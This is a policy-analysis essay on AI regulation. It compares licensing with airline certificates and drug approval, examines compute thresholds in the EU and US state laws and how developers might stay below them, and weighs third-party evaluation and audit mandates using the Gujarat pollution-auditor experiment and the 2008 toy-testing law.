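The Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new trunk airline in forty years. A Senate subcommittee reported in 1975 that between 1950 and 1974 the board had received 79 applications from companies wanting to enter scheduled domestic service and had granted none. World Airways asked in 1967 to offer low-fare flights between New York and Los Angeles. The board considered the request for more than six years, then dismissed it because the evidence had become stale.

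An applicant had to show that the "public convenience and necessity" required its flights, and existing airlines could argue at the hearing that a newcomer would take their passengers. The existing airlines had never had to pass this test, because the 1938 law gave certificates to airlines that were already flying. The board also had no firm deadline for deciding on an application.

The licence did very little for safety, which a separate agency handled from 1958. That agency also certified airlines that flew within a single state and so did not need the board's permission. These airlines show what would have happened without the licence. In the mid-1970s, a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost $18.75, while a flight of almost the same length from Chicago to Minneapolis, which crossed state lines, cost $38.89. Fuller planes and better weather in California explain some of the difference,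 but the licence still added a great deal to fares elsewhere.

Drug approval keeps companies out too. Since 1962, companies have had to show through controlled trials that a drug is effective as well as safe. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 42 a year before the 1962 change to 16 a year afterward. He concluded that patients had lost more from the reduced supply of new drugs than they had gained from the extra protection.

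His estimate is open to dispute, because the decline had started before 1962 and some of the missing drugs would not have worked. When the Food and Drug Administration applied the new standard to drugs already on sale, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Patients and doctors had been buying these products for years without noticing that they didn't work, so the market was clearly not screening out ineffective drugs by itself.

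Drug approval is defensible because the FDA examines the product. It doesn't ask whether the country needs another drug company, and a competitor can't stop an approval by complaining about lost sales. Applicants know what evidence they need, and the FDA aims to decide most standard applications within about ten months of accepting them and urgent ones within six. In 2025 the application fee was about $4.3 million, but a small company could get it waived for its first drug. Makers of generic drugs don't have to repeat the original trials. The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024, many of them from small companies.

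| Feature | Airline certificates | Drug approval |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the applicant | Does the public need another airline on this route? | Is this drug safe, and does it work? |
| Existing suppliers | Exempt from the test | Had to meet the new standard for drugs sold since 1938 |
| Role of competitors | Could argue that entry would hurt them | No say over entry on grounds of lost sales |
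| Time | Years, sometimes without a decision | Published targets of ten or six months |
| New trunk airlines or new drugs | None in forty years | 50 in 2024 |

Approval of AI models could end up like either of these. A bill that required every company to pass the same test of whether its model would help someone make a weapon would have the main virtues of drug approval. But drug regulators can rely on the controlled trial, which scientists trust and companies know how to run. AI has no test that is as well established. If the agency has to rely on its own judgement instead, refusals will be hard to predict or challenge, and companies with good connections will do better. Established firms may do better even without lobbying, because in Carpenter's model of drug approval, a regulator learns to trust the companies it knows.

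A review delay also matters more for many AI models than for drugs. A drug with about twelve years of protected sales would lose about 7% of that time to a ten-month review. The same review would last longer than many AI models remain useful.

### Licensing without written rules

The system that emerged in the summer of 2026 has fewer safeguards than either precedent. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that Trump's order sets no deadline for the government's replies and defines no standard for deciding which models it covers. Developers therefore have little chance of challenging a decision. Just Security had argued that the administration could not lawfully impose mandatory licensing without statutory authority or a new law. In practice, the administration used export controls, which Congress had created for another purpose.

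That purpose shaped the result. A rule about foreign nationals also took a model away from Americans, without any published finding about what the model could do. Even the Center for American Progress, which is hostile to the administration, accepts that acting against the models may have been legitimate. But nobody can tell whether the danger was real or whether Anthropic fixed it, so other developers learned very little about how to make their models acceptable.

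Licensing hurt the leading companies in this case, though its critics usually assume it will help them. Anthropic lost its two best models for 19 days and OpenAI's launch was delayed by 12 days, while companies with weaker or open models carried on. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry began to miss Biden-style regulation. Incumbents can't plan around an official's change of mind the way they can around a strict rule.

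Discretion also gives officials something to bargain with. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration could demand concessions from a developer that can't earn money from its model until the government agrees. When the export controls were imposed, Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department's attempt to label it a supply-chain risk since February. That doesn't prove the controls were a reprisal, but written criteria would have let the company check whether officials had treated it like everyone else.

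Still, discretion may favour the leaders as a group even when it hurts one of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave feedback on the draft framework, according to The Next Web. Companies not invited to the meetings didn't know what it contained. A challenger approaching the frontier may therefore have to guess at rules that its largest competitors have already read and commented on.

The administration has a fair reason for keeping some of this secret. If it published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers might learn something useful. But an agency could keep the test questions secret and still publish which abilities it looks for, how long a review takes and how to appeal.

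Free-speech law suggests how to limit the remaining discretion. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing of weights should have First Amendment protections, even though courts have not settled whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It required the censor to decide quickly and either grant the licence or go to court to defend the refusal, and it required the court to rule promptly. Applied to AI, these requirements would limit how long the agency could hold up a model, which matters most to a challenger with one model and enough cash for only a few months.

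### A verdict on approval before release

Requiring approval before release addresses the risk of publishing dangerous weights better than any penalty could, if the agency tests for a stated hazard and has the staff to do it. It is poorly suited to risks from internal use unless the law also covers models before release. For harms that a company can repair, a lighter rule usually works as well.

The effect of licensing on competition depends on the details of the rule. If the threshold were fixed, existing models were exempt and the agency had no deadline, approval would protect leaders from the challengers most able to threaten them, as the airline certificates did. If every model above the threshold faced the same test and the agency had to answer within 30 days, a challenger would still pay more than a leader relative to its size, but much of that money would go towards reducing the risk.

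The charge of capture is the weakest of the three. Companies have asked for licensing, opposed it and suffered from an improvised form of it, and nothing in the public record connects any of them to MONITOR's approval requirement. The bill's sponsors can do more to lower the barrier to entry than to dispel the suspicion of capture. Whatever the leading companies had hoped for, they would have much less to gain from the bill if it included a deadline and covered existing models.

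## Applying the steps to compute thresholds

Any licensing bill has to specify which models need a licence, and lighter laws have to specify who must publish a safety plan or report an accident. Legislators have mostly done this with a threshold for training compute, measured in operations (FLOP). The threshold determines which models and companies the law's duties apply to, but doesn't make any model safer by itself. Most of the analysis therefore concerns question 3 of Step 1, whether the trigger covers the right models and companies.

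### How to estimate training compute

For a standard language model, a good estimate is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

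Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used to train AI models, gives the same figure. That figure is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but 38% of the 10²⁶ threshold in American state laws. To reach 10²⁶, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

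Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only that part counts towards the estimate of training compute. V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

The developer knows these numbers, but outsiders often don't. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the companies with the most capable models increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes. Epoch AI then has to estimate compute from other evidence, such as benchmark scores, and its score-based estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, so the true figure could easily be on either side of 10²⁶.

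### The thresholds in five laws

| Law | Training compute | Revenue or cost condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None | In force |
| California's SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ | Training compute worth more than $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
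| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect in January 2027, with some duties starting in 2028 |

The RAISE Act's revenue threshold replaced the $100 million computing-cost condition in the June 2025 version, but older summaries still quote that condition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as substantially harmonised and, in practice, a national standard.

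Unlike the other thresholds, the EU's creates a presumption. A general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP counts as a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. According to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the Act also allows officials to use benchmarks and other technical evidence to classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

The laws also differ on which computing to count. The EU's text includes the computing used to generate artificial training data. California's definition, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, includes reinforcement learning but doesn't mention artificial data.

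### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made the fullest case for compute. More training compute usually reduces a model's prediction errors, a model with fewer errors is usually more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. They admit that none of these links is exact and that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 and their errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

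Heim and Koessler preferred compute anyway, for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it before training, while there is still time to secure the weights. Using less of it generally makes the model worse, so a threshold is hard to evade. A cloud provider can check the total without seeing the developer's code. Compute also rises with the developer's budget, so a high threshold exempts small companies. They therefore wanted to use compute only as a first filter, to identify which developers must notify the government and test their models. The precautions each model needs would then depend on the test results.

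The cloud check is weaker than it appears for a company like Google, which trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres. The other practical points are sound.

Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI developer Cohere, took the opposite view. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number. Cleaner data and better training methods were also helping small models overtake much larger ones. For example, Cohere's Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters.

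Some of these comparisons exaggerate the problem because they count parameters instead of training operations. Falcon 180B had more than twenty times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, which beat it, but used only about five times as much training compute because Meta trained the smaller model on far more text. Still, the weaker model used more compute, which is a problem for anyone who wants compute to indicate danger. All four models were below 10²⁵ operations, so they show that compute and capability are only loosely linked, but not that a dangerous model fell below the threshold.

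Heim and Koessler replied that the essay lacked nuance about what thresholds are for, but both sides thought compute was a crude measure. They disagreed mostly about whether it is good enough to decide who has to report and test.

### Reasoning, distillation and open weights

Developments since then have mostly supported Hooker's argument. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. This reasoning uses computing power every time someone runs the model, but doesn't count as training compute. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 10¹⁴ operations, while 50,000 tokens of reasoning take about 10¹⁶, a hundred times as many, with no change in the model's training compute.

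*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a threshold could match those above it by using more computing when it runs. But the paper also says that a model like GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times as much. A legislature can't easily count this computing toward the threshold, because the total would depend on how each customer uses the model.

The training that teaches a model to reason counts toward the compute threshold in SB 53. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite industry observers who estimate that everything after the initial training uses 10 to 20% of the total compute. They also list questions that a law would have to answer before anyone could be sure of the total, such as whether a failed training run counts and how to treat a model that keeps learning after its release.

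Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs, creates another gap. In an invented example, a developer trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A larger model with a trillion parameters writes 2 trillion of those tokens, which takes another 4 × 10²⁴. Even if the law counts both, as the EU's does, the total is 7 × 10²⁴ and the small model is exempt. That total leaves out the computing used to train the larger model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) includes distillation and reasoning at the time of use among the main threats to compute thresholds.

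Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding a few months later. Epoch AI thinks o1 took more than 10²⁵ operations to train and that the mini models probably took less. If so, the EU's threshold would catch o1 but miss a model that was about as good at coding. DeepSeek's R1, which the company built on V3, also came close to o1 on mathematics and coding tests in January 2025. Coding skill matters for cyberattacks, but these results don't show whether either model could help someone make a biological weapon.

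Better chips, competition and more efficient software can all lower the price of using a model without changing the compute needed to train it. Epoch AI reports that the price of using models at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Lower prices matter for thresholds mainly because they make long reasoning affordable.

The best-known estimate for training itself comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in mid-2024 would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ after two years and 4.4 × 10²⁴ after three, which is below even the EU's threshold. The estimate is uncertain, but even at the slow end of its range, with a halving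 every 14 months, the figure after two years would be about 3 × 10²⁵. A fixed threshold therefore misses more and more models with the abilities that worried legislators when they set it.

Open-weight models also limit what a threshold can achieve. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best of them four months behind the best closed models in June, and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the gap at about three months in December. Some open models may well have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a threshold could still cover them. But if a law makes a closed model's developer add safeguards and leaves a similar open model alone, a weapon-maker may only have to wait about three months for the open one. Both estimates compare general ability, so the delay for a particular dangerous skill could be shorter or longer.

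### How many models and companies the thresholds cover

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models from 12 developers that were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and it couldn't rule out another 22. The developers included OpenAI and Google, but also France's Mistral, the startup Inflection and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only two models, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10²⁶, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative.

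Two forecasts from that spring extend the count. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected the total computing power available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) combined trends in investment, chips and the number of models released.

| Date | Models above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ | Source |
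|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 | Epoch AI's public data |
| End of 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | Kumar and Manning's forecast |
| Start of 2027 | – | About 30 (10 to 80) | Epoch AI's forecast |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | Kumar and Manning's forecast |
| 2030 | – | 235 (61 to 528) | Epoch AI's forecast |

Kumar and Manning's ranges should contain the true number nine times out of ten if their assumptions are right, while Epoch AI's ranges cover a cautious and an aggressive scenario.

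So far the public count looks lower than the forecasts. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* said in the summer of 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶. Secrecy may explain much of the difference, but developers may also have used their computing for other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies invested heavily in experiments to find better training methods. Grok 4, which had the largest known training run at about 5 × 10²⁶, was not markedly better than models with smaller runs, such as GPT-5. If that pattern lasts, compute will be a poor guide to capability even among leading models.

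These totals overstate how many companies have to comply. They are cumulative, so they include models that nobody sells any more. One company may also have trained ten of the models counted. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American companies at the frontier. The heavier duties in the state laws probably apply to about that many, plus some foreign developers whose models people in those states can use.

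Calculating the recall of these thresholds requires testing the models below them, but recall may be close to zero for models designed for biology. Epoch AI looked for publicly disclosed biology models at 10²⁵ or above and found none. The state laws also cover only general-purpose models, so a drug-discovery model like the one in Step 1 would be exempt at any size. Heim and Koessler would leave such models to other laws, which is reasonable only if those laws exist.

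SB 53 also leaves a gap within the companies it covers, because a large developer's safety framework has to cover only its models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI must have a framework, but that framework would not have to cover another small reasoning model like o3-mini.

### Who pays as computing gets cheaper

In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that training a model cost about $70 million with 10²⁶ operations and $7 million with 10²⁵. They assumed cheap chip rental and counted only the final training run, so a developer's full costs would be much higher. They also cited a finding that computing power per dollar doubles about every 2.1 years. On that trend, the estimates would fall to about $36 million and $3.6 million by mid-2026, and to about $19 million and $1.9 million by mid-2028.

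The argument that these thresholds keep entrants out is weak. A company that can spend $36 million on one training run is not small in the usual sense, and the revenue threshold in the state laws exempts many such companies from the heavier duties. Under SB 53, a developer above 10²⁶ operations with less than $500 million in revenue has fairly light duties. It must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It must also not make misleading statements about catastrophic risks. One employee could probably do most of this work.

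The charge is stronger against the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower and has no revenue cutoff. Developers above it must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. If this work cost as much as the $5 million duty in Step 3, a startup could pay more each year to comply than it paid for the computing in its final training run. More companies will be in this position as computing gets cheaper, unless the Commission raises the threshold.

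SB 1047's cost condition would have dealt with this automatically. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in mid-2024 and would buy about 5.3 × 10²⁶ in mid-2028. The effective threshold would have risen each year, and challengers catching up with older models would have stayed below it. But models as dangerous as those covered in 2024 would also have become exempt because they were cheaper to train.

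A revenue threshold can also exempt a dangerous model. An AI company can raise billions of dollars from investors before it sells anything, and an open-weight developer may earn little from a model that millions of people download. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that the state may then need more legislation. But the law gives the state few ways to notice when smaller developers' models become that dangerous, because those developers don't have to assess these risks or publish the results.

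Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies may also keep their models just below the threshold. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations could cut it to 9.9 × 10²⁵ and lose only 6% of the computing. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so the cut would put the developer roughly two weeks behind. A leader planning 5 × 10²⁶ would have to give up four-fifths of its computing, which it is very unlikely to do. A challenger near the threshold with revenue above $500 million therefore has the most reason to cut, since staying below would free it from the heavier duties. Outsiders can't tell whether this is happening while developers keep their figures secret.

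### Who chose the numbers

The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 names three advocacy groups as the bill's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Amendments on 5 September 2025 gave the bill its present form, about three weeks before the governor signed it. Anthropic's revenue was well above the revenue threshold by the time the law took effect, so the exemption that Amodei says the company helped to propose didn't reduce its duties. The exemption may still have helped Anthropic politically by giving startups less reason to oppose the bill.

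The 10²⁶ figure appeared in President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 and then in SB 1047, before SB 53 used it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. The evidence suggests that one legislature borrowed from another, not from a company's lobbyists, although text-matching software would flag the overlap as copying. Hooker's complaint that nobody justified the number is a good reason to doubt that it fits the risk, but it is poor evidence of capture, because officials who didn't know where to draw the line might well pick a power of ten.

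Critics of thresholds also have interests. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper that draws on Hooker's essay, suggests that governments consider thresholds that change over time. Cohere competes with larger developers, and a threshold that rose with the biggest training runs would probably leave it exempt. An analyst who records Anthropic's requests should also record Cohere's, though Cohere's interest doesn't weaken Hooker's evidence.

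### Three other triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on a company's spending. In their illustrative text, a law would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It would cover everything the company does, including its small reasoning models, security and internal use of AI. A startup would know it was exempt without counting computing operations. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, which they could use if a company split its spending among subsidiaries that might otherwise be exempt.

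They concede that this trigger would miss danger from companies behind the frontier. If a model that cost $20 million could help someone make a biological weapon, a rule for billion-dollar companies would do nothing about it. They have no good answer for that case and mainly suggest protecting critical infrastructure against misuse.

A trigger based on measured capability would fit the hazard best, since it would cover any model that gave dangerous help, whatever it cost to train. But it is much harder to use, because a developer wouldn't know its duties before training, and every startup might have to pay for tests to find out whether the law applied. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under the law. A government laboratory could reduce both the testing costs and this incentive by choosing models to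 test and paying for the tests itself.

The other option is to let an agency update the compute threshold, as the European Commission already can. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year from January 2027, but only legislators can make them. Heim and Koessler point out that more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper computing and evidence that covered models are harmless are reasons to raise it. With good arguments on both sides, lobbyists could easily find one that suited their clients. Incumbents might ask for a lower threshold to catch challengers, or a higher one to escape the rule themselves.

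A formula would leave less room for lobbying. Kumar and Manning considered covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 such models a year through 2028, which an agency could plan for. The largest known run used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold would now be 5 × 10²⁵. If one company then trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would jump to 5 × 10²⁶. The formula protects challengers well, but as with any threshold that rises with the frontier, the newly exempt models would be no safer than before.

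One amendment could give SB 53 much of the benefit of a company-based trigger. It would require any developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and has more than $500 million in revenue to apply its safety framework to all its general-purpose models, including distilled ones and small ones that reason at length. The law would then cover models like o3-mini without adding duties for companies with less revenue. By the dominance test in Step 2, the amended law would be better than the present one unless the extra work deterred challengers just above $500 million. Dangerous models from smaller companies would still be exempt, and finding those requires testing models that no compute threshold would select.

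## Applying the steps to mandatory evaluations and audits

Training compute can help identify which models deserve a closer look, but finding out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon requires testing it. Legislators increasingly want outsiders to do the testing, or at least check the company's own tests. In 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring outside audits, the Massachusetts Senate considered a stricter one, and six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors.

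### Testing, auditing and certifying

People use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely for three kinds of work.

A capability evaluation tests the model, for example to see how much further novices get in planning an experiment with it than with a search engine. This measures the hazard but does not show what the company will do about it.

In a compliance audit, the auditor reads records and interviews staff to learn whether the company followed its own safety plan. If the plan requires a test before every release, the auditor checks that the tests took place but may have no duty to ask whether they were any good.

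Certification checks a company or product against a standard that someone else wrote, so it covers only the hazards in that standard. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an assessment firm describes a new scheme for AI agents that combines an established security examination with a certificate called AIUC-1 and repeats the technical tests every quarter.

A dangerous model can go on sale even when its evaluators, auditor and certifier all do their jobs properly. Suppose a company's plan says it will withhold a model only if the model outperforms an expert biologist. Evaluators find that the model falls short of the expert but gives novices a great deal of help. The auditor reports that the company followed its plan, and the certifier, whose standard concerns customers' data, renews the certificate.

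Even a test that finds the danger protects nobody unless someone acts on it. A rough estimate of what a testing mandate achieves is:

Share of dangerous models dealt with = share detected × share of findings that reach someone with power to act × share acted on in time

If tests detect 60% of dangerous models, 90% of those findings reach someone with the power to act, and that person acts in time in half the cases, the mandate leads to timely action on 27% of dangerous models. Better tests that detect 90% would raise this to about 40%. But if the mandate requires no response to a bad result, companies act only as often as they would have voluntarily, and better tests add little.

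### Five choices that decide whom a mandate serves

- **Who chooses the evaluator?** A company that chooses can replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one. An agency that chooses can prevent this, but may send someone who doesn't understand the model.
- **Who pays?** An evaluator who depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it, even if the contract forbids payment by result.
- **Who sets the standard?** If each company sets its own, a vague promise is the easiest to keep. If the leading companies set one for everybody, it may require methods that only they can afford.
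- **Who sees the result?** A report that stays with the board can't warn customers or the government. Publishing everything could help an attacker.
- **What does a bad result trigger?** It might be a fine, a repair deadline, a halt to the release or nothing at all.

The first two choices mostly determine whether an evaluator will report honestly, and the last two mostly determine whether honest findings have any effect. The third can turn a safety measure into a barrier to entry even if everyone acts honestly.

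### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on these choices took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

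For that group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers returned to some of the factories to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other 240 factories kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were reporting whatever their clients needed.

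Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

The regulator could already punish serious violations, for instance by closing a factory or cutting off its electricity. More honest audits made those penalties a greater threat, so the result doesn't show that honest reports are enough without penalties. In a second experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues had the same regulator inspect some factories about twice as often. Average emissions hardly changed, because the regulator reserved its heavy penalties for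 extreme polluters, most of which it was already finding.

The 2013 experiment changed how auditors were chosen, how they were paid and how their work was re-checked all at once, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. A legislator who adopts only the cheapest of the three shouldn't expect the full effect.

### How far the result carries over to AI

AI developers that choose and pay their evaluators create the same conflict of interest as the factories did. That part of the result should apply well to AI, because working on AI doesn't make people less inclined to please a client.

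The re-checks are harder to copy in AI evaluations. Particulates have a legal limit and an agreed method of measurement, so a second engineer can show that the first was wrong. If two teams disagree about whether a chatbot helps novices plan an attack, one may be dishonest, but they may also differ in skill or have asked different questions. Re-checks suit compliance audits better, since a second auditor can establish whether a promised test took place or how many employees had access to the weights.

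Random assignment also works less well here than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of factories and many interchangeable auditors. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier, and some of the people best able to test their models used to work for them or hope to in future. An agency could still assign evaluators from an approved list, exclude anyone with a conflict of interest and change the assignments every year or two.

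Central payment needs no such adjustment. If legislators set the industry levy suggested in Step 2 in proportion to revenue, central payment would also spare a challenger some of the fixed cost.

But the payment has to reward careful work, and the obvious way of doing this can fail. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to model a market in which private regulators check AI companies. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests, and the companies see its choice before deciding whether to be careful.

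Suppose the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company a regulator catches. If good tests scare companies into behaving safely, the regulator that bought them catches nobody and earns no bounty, so it stops investing. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators every time except when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. In a simplified version of this scheme, careful work pays if:

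g × d > c

Here g is the government's payment, d is the chance that it discovers a missed fault, and c is the extra cost of doing the work well. If the payment is $3 million and good work costs an extra $1 million, the government must discover more than a third of missed faults to make careful work more profitable. At a discovery rate of one in five, a careless evaluator expects to keep $2.4 million, while a careful one nets $2 million.

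This is theory, and the simplified version assumes that careful evaluators never miss anything. But it explains why the re-checks in Gujarat mattered. For catastrophic risks, d will be close to zero unless the government repeats some of the tests itself.

### The toy-testing law of 2008

A testing mandate can burden the companies that did least to cause it, as American toy safety law shows. In August 2007 Mattel, the world's largest toymaker, recalled nearly a million Chinese-made toys because of lead paint, and more recalls followed. The next year Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which lowered the lead limit and required makers of children's products to have them tested by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission had accepted.

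The test is a fixed cost for each design. If testing a wooden train costs $2,000, a workshop that sells 200 pays $10 a train, while a company that sells a million pays a fifth of a cent. Small makers formed the Handmade Toy Alliance to campaign for relief, and the German toymaker Selecta left the American market, blaming the cost of testing.

The law also let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if the commission found that it would protect consumers at least as well as an outside one. The laboratory had to shield its results from the company's influence, and its staff had to be able to report pressure to the commission confidentially. In 2009 the commission accepted several laboratories belonging to Mattel, whose recalls had helped bring about the law. Mattel could then test its own toys, while a carpenter who had never used lead paint had to pay an outside laboratory.

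Permission to test in-house made some sense as a safety measure, because staff at a large toymaker's laboratory may know more about toys than staff at a general one. But only a company big enough to own a laboratory could use the permission, so an analyst who looked only at the testing requirement would have missed half of the advantage to large companies.

Relief came slowly. The commission postponed enforcement of some of the testing until the end of 2011. In August 2011, Congress let makers with revenue of $1 million or less skip outside testing for some requirements if they made no more than 7,500 of a product. These makers still had to meet the safety limits, and everyone still needed outside tests for the most serious hazards, including lead paint and small parts that a child could choke on.

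That compromise fits the risk fairly well, and Congress could have enacted it in 2008. The state AI laws avoid one mistake by exempting smaller companies from the start. A later amendment could still repeat the other mistake by accepting a developer's internal safety team in place of an outside evaluator.

### Illinois, Massachusetts and the White House

Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly compliance audit. The Massachusetts plan has a similar audit and adds an outside evaluation of the models every four months. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment that Senator Rush offered to an economic development bill in July, sets out the plan. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) is a voluntary agreement of 29 September between President Trump and six companies.

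| Choice | Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts amendment: model evaluations | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer, unless the state arranges other funding | Not specified |
| Who sets the standard? | Largely the developer, in its safety framework | The evaluator, with state standards for evaluators' qualifications | The companies |
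| Who sees the result? | The state; the public gets a summary and a redacted report | The public, with redactions | A committee of the company's board |
| What does a bad result trigger? | Possible fines if the developer broke the law | Publication | Internal repairs, with no penalty |

In Illinois, the audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer substantially complied. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. That bars the auditor from owning the developer's shares but presumably not from earning a large fee from it every year, which was the problem in Gujarat.

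The audit strengthens the rule on question 5 of Step 1, because someone outside the company now checks whether it kept its promises, but it does much less on question 4. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, each framework must address risk assessment, safeguards, outside evaluations and the internal use of models. But the company decides most of what it promises under these headings. If an auditor will check every promise, a cautious lawyer may advise making fewer. For example, "We will test each model for biological risks with at least 50 novices" could become "We will consider appropriate testing."

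Fines for breaking the law reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can seek them, according to Latham & Watkins. For a developer with $30 billion in revenue, $3 million is 0.01%. Publication may worry the developer more, since business customers will be able to read that it didn't do what it had promised.

The 90-day start could put a challenger at a disadvantage. A developer that crosses the revenue threshold in 2029 will need an auditor at once, while the leaders may have had theirs under contract for a year. Giving newly covered companies longer to find an auditor would be a simple fix.

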